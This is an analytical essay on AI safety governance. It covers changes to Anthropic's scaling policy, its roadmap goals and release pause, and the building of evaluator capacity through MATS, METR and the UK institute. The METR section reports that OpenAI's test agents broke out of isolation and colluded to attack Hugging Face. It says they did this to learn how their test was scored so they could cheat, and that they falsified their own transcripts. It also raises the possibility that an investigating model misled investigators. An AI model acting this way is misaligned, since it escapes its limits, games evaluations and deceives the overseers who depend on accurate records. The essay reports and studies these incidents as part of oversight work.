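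Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, which is partial evidence that Anthropic didn't simply abandon its policy when the tests for Opus 4.6 became awkward. It is only partial because the company could already see these thresholds approaching in early 2025.

Critics argue that a promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, outsiders have learned nothing about what it will do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is good. Mowshowitz sympathises with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

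The ASL-3 safeguards are a partial answer to this, since Anthropic built them under a promise it could have withdrawn. A revocable promise can still set priorities inside a company and give staff a commitment to cite. It reassures competitors and governments much less because, like the seller in Schelling's house example, they need to see that the company would lose something substantial by breaking it.

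Under version 3.0, the main consequence for Anthropic of missing its goals is embarrassment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals at the automated-research threshold, and that the company says missing its goals would reflect poorly on it. How much of a penalty this is depends on how honestly Anthropic records whether it met them.

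### How the roadmap goals have fared

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, target date and stated confidence of each goal that the company has completed, changed or dropped. The table shows how the eight goals of February 2026 stood at the last update.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
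| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unfinished |
| Match outside testers at getting past the safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
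| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with more areas added |

The best evidence of progress is on the goal of getting past safeguards, because Anthropic had said in February how it would judge success. It compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, using eight questions and three generations of filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic wrote and marked the test itself, but people outside the company can at least see what it measured.

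Anthropic did less well on its goal of checking against its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It had intended to test its arguments for the models' alignment thoroughly by building deliberately misaligned models, but admits that it did less of this than planned. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, which was reasonable because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The unfinished testing was a missed target, and Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline while it considered which alignment goals would be most useful.

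A follow-up security goal falls somewhere in between. Anthropic had until 15 May to finish an inventory of what extremely secure research would require. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. In October it considered the main parts of the goal broadly achieved, although it had put little work into physical security. The company explained the delay before the original deadline passed, and the reason was plausible, but outsiders could not check whether the other work was more urgent.

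Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to meet them. By that standard, the first eight months went fairly well. But the goals it had met by October were mostly reports, proposals and prototypes, and it had yet to make the large changes to security and monitoring.

### When the threshold arrived

In February, Anthropic thought AI might dramatically accelerate top research teams' work as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. AI reached that threshold sooner. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if it observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. The doubling must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing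 power would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its 15 July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

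Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing with the American securities regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

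The policy's duties depend on whether a single model has crossed the threshold or only the company as a whole has. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only the company as a whole has crossed it, that duty may not apply yet. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic will develop imminently, but only if the company has a clear lead.

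Three of the eight roadmap goals were still open when the threshold was reached, and the broad security work was not due to be finished for another eight months. As with the Thames Barrier, the warning may have come too late for the response to be ready in time. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if the required safeguards were not ready, but version 3.4 allowed it to continue.

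Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause counts against the view that the company would never hold back once it had dropped its promise. It also weakens the claim that a company cannot hold back on its own, at least for releases.

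The pause is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023. Amodei (2026) announced the narrower pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A model that the public cannot use can still do research inside the company, where automated research would cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch.

### Moving the commitment into law

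Amodei now wants governments to require safety measures that companies will not commit to alone. The essay proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of frontier development. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as a start on following these principles. In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support evaluators inside companies. By 15 January, it aims to publish either a proposal on the pace of development or its reasons for not making one.

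OpenAI also proposed in November that developers agree on capability limits and revise them over time. A shared limit would address the objection that a company that stops alone only falls behind its competitors. But someone would have to decide when to raise the limit, and if the developers decide together, they could all find reasons to raise it just as it begins to constrain them.

Legislation would make commitments harder to withdraw, but it could also make mistakes harder to correct. If Anthropic's first policy had been law, the company might have needed a legislature's permission to stop using a safety margin that nobody could measure. A law could avoid this by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate and letting an independent regulator judge the evidence. Version 3.0 recommends something similar for the industry, with outside bodies deciding which arguments are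 good enough.

### Telling learning from escape

A company may change its safety commitments because it has learned from new evidence or because it wants to escape ones that have become inconvenient. These motives can be hard to tell apart, since the evidence and the inconvenience often appear at the same time. The timing of a change is a useful clue to the motive but can mislead.

Anthropic narrowed the automated-research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR thought might have crossed it. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down and overall progress stays level. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic was trying to avoid its commitment, but four months later the company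 announced that it had met the narrower threshold.

A more informative question is whether the new rule protects against the same danger as well as the old one did. Testing every six months instead of every three may have produced better tests, and outsiders could check whether it did. Replacing a promise to stop with a promise to work on security does not give the same protection, however good the reasons. Version 3.0 therefore looks mixed. Anthropic had learned that detailed lists of safeguards become outdated and that its tests could not settle the hardest question, but it also released itself from an obligation that was likely to become expensive.

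Outsiders can already see some of what they need to judge such changes. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions and keeps its old goals online. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company has a stronger reason to be accurate in its filing with the securities regulator than in a blog post. METR could disagree publicly about the July models, although Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review.

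Some checks require access inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its own risk assessors, and according to Amodei some have begun work. These evaluators could see whether staff moved from a delayed goal to more urgent work. The policy warns against using reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI companies, so a philanthropic funder could help by paying the reviewers.

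Companies could also make it harder to change a rule at the last moment. Currently, Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. Anthropic could instead promise to give six months' notice before weakening any threshold or safeguard, and to publish an outside reviewer's opinion with the proposal. It could still tighten the rules immediately in an emergency. This promise would be no harder to revoke than the others, but outsiders could easily see if the company broke it.

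The pause on releases is a similar test. If Anthropic names the safeguards it is waiting for and resumes when independent evaluators confirm that they work, outsiders will have good reason to trust its judgement next time. If it resumes with those safeguards unfinished because a competitor has released a stronger model, they will have reason to doubt its next promise.

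## What adaptive capacity has delivered in AI safety

Independent evaluators can check whether Anthropic's safeguards work only if someone has already trained and paid the evaluators and persuaded the company to give them access. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, then director of the research centre GovAI, argued that preparing people for such situations is most of what research in this field achieves.

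Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research. Under the product model, a study's value lies in its written answers, as with vaccine research. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from the work's effects on the people who do it. They learn about arms control or competition law, meet officials, earn a reputation that makes ministers listen, and train junior colleagues. Dafoe guesses that such by-products account for about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research, but he gives no calculation, and he was running an organisation that produced them. He would still judge researchers largely by their papers, because writing good ones is how people become expert.

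Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. He compares this to the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but he could not have foreseen the espionage, the disputes over Eastern Europe or the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Robert Oppenheimer could help produce the most serious proposal because he already had the knowledge and the trust of people in power. But the example also counts against Dafoe, because the experts failed even though they were ready and had access. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped the proposal, Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it poorly, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed.

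### Five kinds of capacity

Organisations build the parts of adaptive capacity at different speeds and lose them in different ways.

| Part | How organisations build it | Time needed | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Fellowships and work alongside experts | Months to begin, years to become senior | Staff leave and skills become outdated |
| Unrestricted money | Grants with no fixed purpose | None once it arrives, though spending it well takes staff | A donor fails or changes its mind |
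| Technical tools | Engineering and regular use | Usually months | New models outgrow them |
| Access and trust | Agreements and a record of careful work | Often years | A leak, a quarrel or a change of management |
| Authority to act | Laws and binding contracts | Often years | Repeal, exemptions or too few staff to use it |

Even the general-purpose resources that Ord recommended building in 2014 can disappear, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another.

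American audit laws show how slowly authority over AI companies can grow. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) traces state proposals for outside audits of AI companies to a Californian bill that failed in 2024. New York's legislators dropped the requirement from their bill. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026, but its auditors only check whether companies keep their own promises. A stronger bill in Massachusetts would require yearly audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin reports that there aren't enough qualified people to do this work, so the state could gain the authority before anyone can use it.

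### More money than people

The number of people working on AI safety has grown quickly, but not as quickly as funding. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time in the field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, growth of about 40 per cent a year. Coefficient Giving's spending doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026.

METR is an example of the resulting shortage. It has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider interview relayed in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says she can raise the money to make it many times larger but cannot find the people. Irwin writes that in October six of its staff were promised close to employee-level access to an AI company. Assigning six people to each of the five companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments would take 30 of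 its 35 staff.

Training programmes are supposed to relieve this shortage. One of the largest, MATS, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows in four years, with about 80 per cent of alumni now working directly in AI safety or security. About 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn wrote the short-timeline plan. Both percentages cover only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to another MATS announcement.

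These figures show where people went but not how many would have gone there anyway. MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows from about 2,200 applicants, and people who can win a place have other ways into the field. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power. If 50 of every 100 fellows would have entered safety work without the programme and 80 do so with it, the stipends and computing power cost $90,000 for each additional person who enters the field. If 70 would have entered anyway, the cost is $270,000. These estimates exclude housing, offices and staff.

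A 2025 survey of alumni does little to narrow this range. MATS received 123 replies and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Its analysis is also inconsistent. In the text, MATS reports that 50 to 80 per cent or more work at AI safety organisations, but the table gives 83 to 100 per cent for every cohort. MATS also ranks connections and credentials above skill as the programme's main benefits, but the most common answer in the table is better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. MATS could learn more by following up the applicants whom mentors ranked just below the cut-off. If most of them also work in AI safety, the programme changed fewer careers than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

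### METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and three investigators started work at the company that evening. They published their report four weeks later.

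In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they carried out the investigation. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, which hired Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, for the job. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment. OpenAI supplied the records and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, which the investigators needed because many of the agents' transcripts were millions of words or symbols long.

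Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly aimed to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that goal.

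The investigators' experience mattered most when they checked whether their records were complete. During their second visit, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to its author. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to the 285 or so transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, found that those transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see about 1,200 more. This time they could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent. In the fuller records, they also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which a team that only summarised the first batch would have missed.

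METR had spent most of its history measuring what AI could do, so its staff were adapting existing skills to a new job. But METR had partly foreseen the need, and planning as well as flexibility helped it start quickly. It had already documented dozens of incidents, and six of the seven questions it agreed on with OpenAI closely resembled ones in its proposal. It had also built a relationship with the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), OpenAI and three other developers had given it more access to private information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before.

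### What the investigators could not do

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, their compromise of more OpenAI systems after 13 July, the causes of the behaviour in training, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

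Readers replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected strongly to these terms. One argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent, since METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period open to examination. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

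The worry about goodwill has some support in the report. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their access depended on trust, and wanting to keep that trust gave them a reason to be gentle. Withdrawing would have protected their independence, but they would have missed almost everything they learned. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to choose between independence and access.

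### The UK institute

The British government built expertise in AI safety before it had any law to enforce. In 2023 it gave £100 million to a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, whose main job was to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had not yet done so. By the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute had staff and money within months, but it needed more than a year to get regular access to models, and companies could still refuse.

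The institute has since done much that a testing laboratory would not normally do. It created the Alignment Project, the research fund that OpenAI contributed to. METR lists the institute as a donor and partner, and institute staff mentor MATS fellows. The institute has also published an incident report, cited by Wijk and colleagues, on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity tests. These new roles are better evidence of adaptability than the number of models it has tested, although nobody knows how much the work has reduced the danger. The institute lost experienced staff when some left to start Resolution, but their experience remains in the field.

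### Capacity that vanished or changed sides

Unrestricted money can disappear quickly. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, much of it to reducing long-term risks. In November FTX collapsed. The fund's whole staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some groups faced demands to return money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, where Barnes's team was then based, said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

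METR now names more than a dozen sources of funding and accepts no money from AI companies or their employees, though it uses free computing credits from the companies. Many other groups depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Having several donors protects a group less than it seems to if the donors' fortunes all come from AI shares. A reserve covering a year's costs would protect a grantee better against a sudden loss of funding, but funders often dislike seeing their grants sit in a bank account.

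People trained in AI safety can also go on to work on AI capabilities. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, from 2024, identified three alumni who described their work that way. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the company's base models, while another was working on start-ups meant to improve safety. Three is a small number, but alumni who had left safety work were probably less likely to answer. The 2025 survey found many alumni at frontier AI companies but did not make clear what they did there.

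The largest case is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff, including safety researchers, founded in 2021. It pioneered if-then commitments and pays for a great deal of safety research. It also became one of the strongest competitors in the race its founders worried about, a danger Karnofsky saw in the careful AI company in his playbook. Informed people disagree about whether this counts as capacity gained or lost, which depends on what the other companies would have done without Anthropic.

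### Holding capacity to account

A treaty campaign has clearly failed if it has no treaty by its deadline, but an organisation that builds capacity can say every year that the need for it has not yet come. Building capacity can also be a way to avoid an argument. If half of a funder's board wants a treaty and half wants domestic licensing, they can all agree to train fifty experts without choosing between the two. Meanwhile, some of the experts leave, and the chance to campaign for either policy may pass.

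Fire brigades face a similar difficulty, since a town may go years without a serious fire, but they can still hold drills and measure how long the engines take to arrive. METR's investigation provides a first set of times for AI safety. The first visit came one day after the proposal was published, and the report came 28 days after the agreement. The investigators spent only six of those 28 days at OpenAI. They asked for fuller records on 3 August and received most of them on 15 August, and several rounds of comments and redactions followed. Signing an agreement beforehand on which records a company must hand over and how quickly it must review a draft might therefore save more time than having faster investigators.

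In a useful drill, a company could give evaluators, without warning, a set of logs in which it had planted evidence of an incident. The funder would record how long the logs took to arrive, how many of the planted events the evaluators found, and how many events they reported that had never happened. The funder could test its fifty experts by calling ten ministries at random and asking who would respond to an AI emergency and under what legal power. If fewer than seven could answer within a day, and the result was no better six months later, it would stop paying for the programme.

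This answers much of the objection, but drills have weaknesses too. They test emergencies that somebody has imagined, and people learn to pass them. They can't show that a minister would act on good advice. They also don't resolve the board's disagreement, so the funder should set a date by which it will choose between the treaty and licensing, however prepared its experts are.

Ordinary work provides another way to check a team's ability. Before July, METR's staff were publishing measurements that outsiders could criticise, so OpenAI and METR's donors already had some idea of the staff's ability when the emergency came. This is a good reason to follow Dafoe's advice and ask for good papers even when they are not the main purpose.

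### If AI does more of the work

AI may soon reduce the need for some of the people the field is struggling to recruit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. This was a small trial of one task, but the Hugging Face investigation offers similar evidence. AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for three people, who could not otherwise have covered the material in time.

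Models' judgement is improving more slowly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on skills needed for AI research. The models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, one of the investigators' AI agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

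More capable AI would reduce the first two problems but not necessarily the third. Evaluators need models from more than one developer and enough money to run them without relying on the company under investigation.

Faster analysis also means that delays in getting access take up a larger share of an investigation's time. Suppose an investigation takes 20 days of analysis and 20 days of waiting for records and permissions. Halving the wait cuts the total by a quarter, from 40 days to 30. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, halving the wait cuts the total by nearly half, from 22 days to 12. And no amount of analysis would have let METR answer the questions that OpenAI had ruled out.

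The funder might therefore train fewer than fifty junior experts and spend the money saved on a few experienced people whom companies and ministries already trust. It could also pay lawyers to draft rights of entry for the next audit bill, since AI can help write such a law but only a legislature can pass it.
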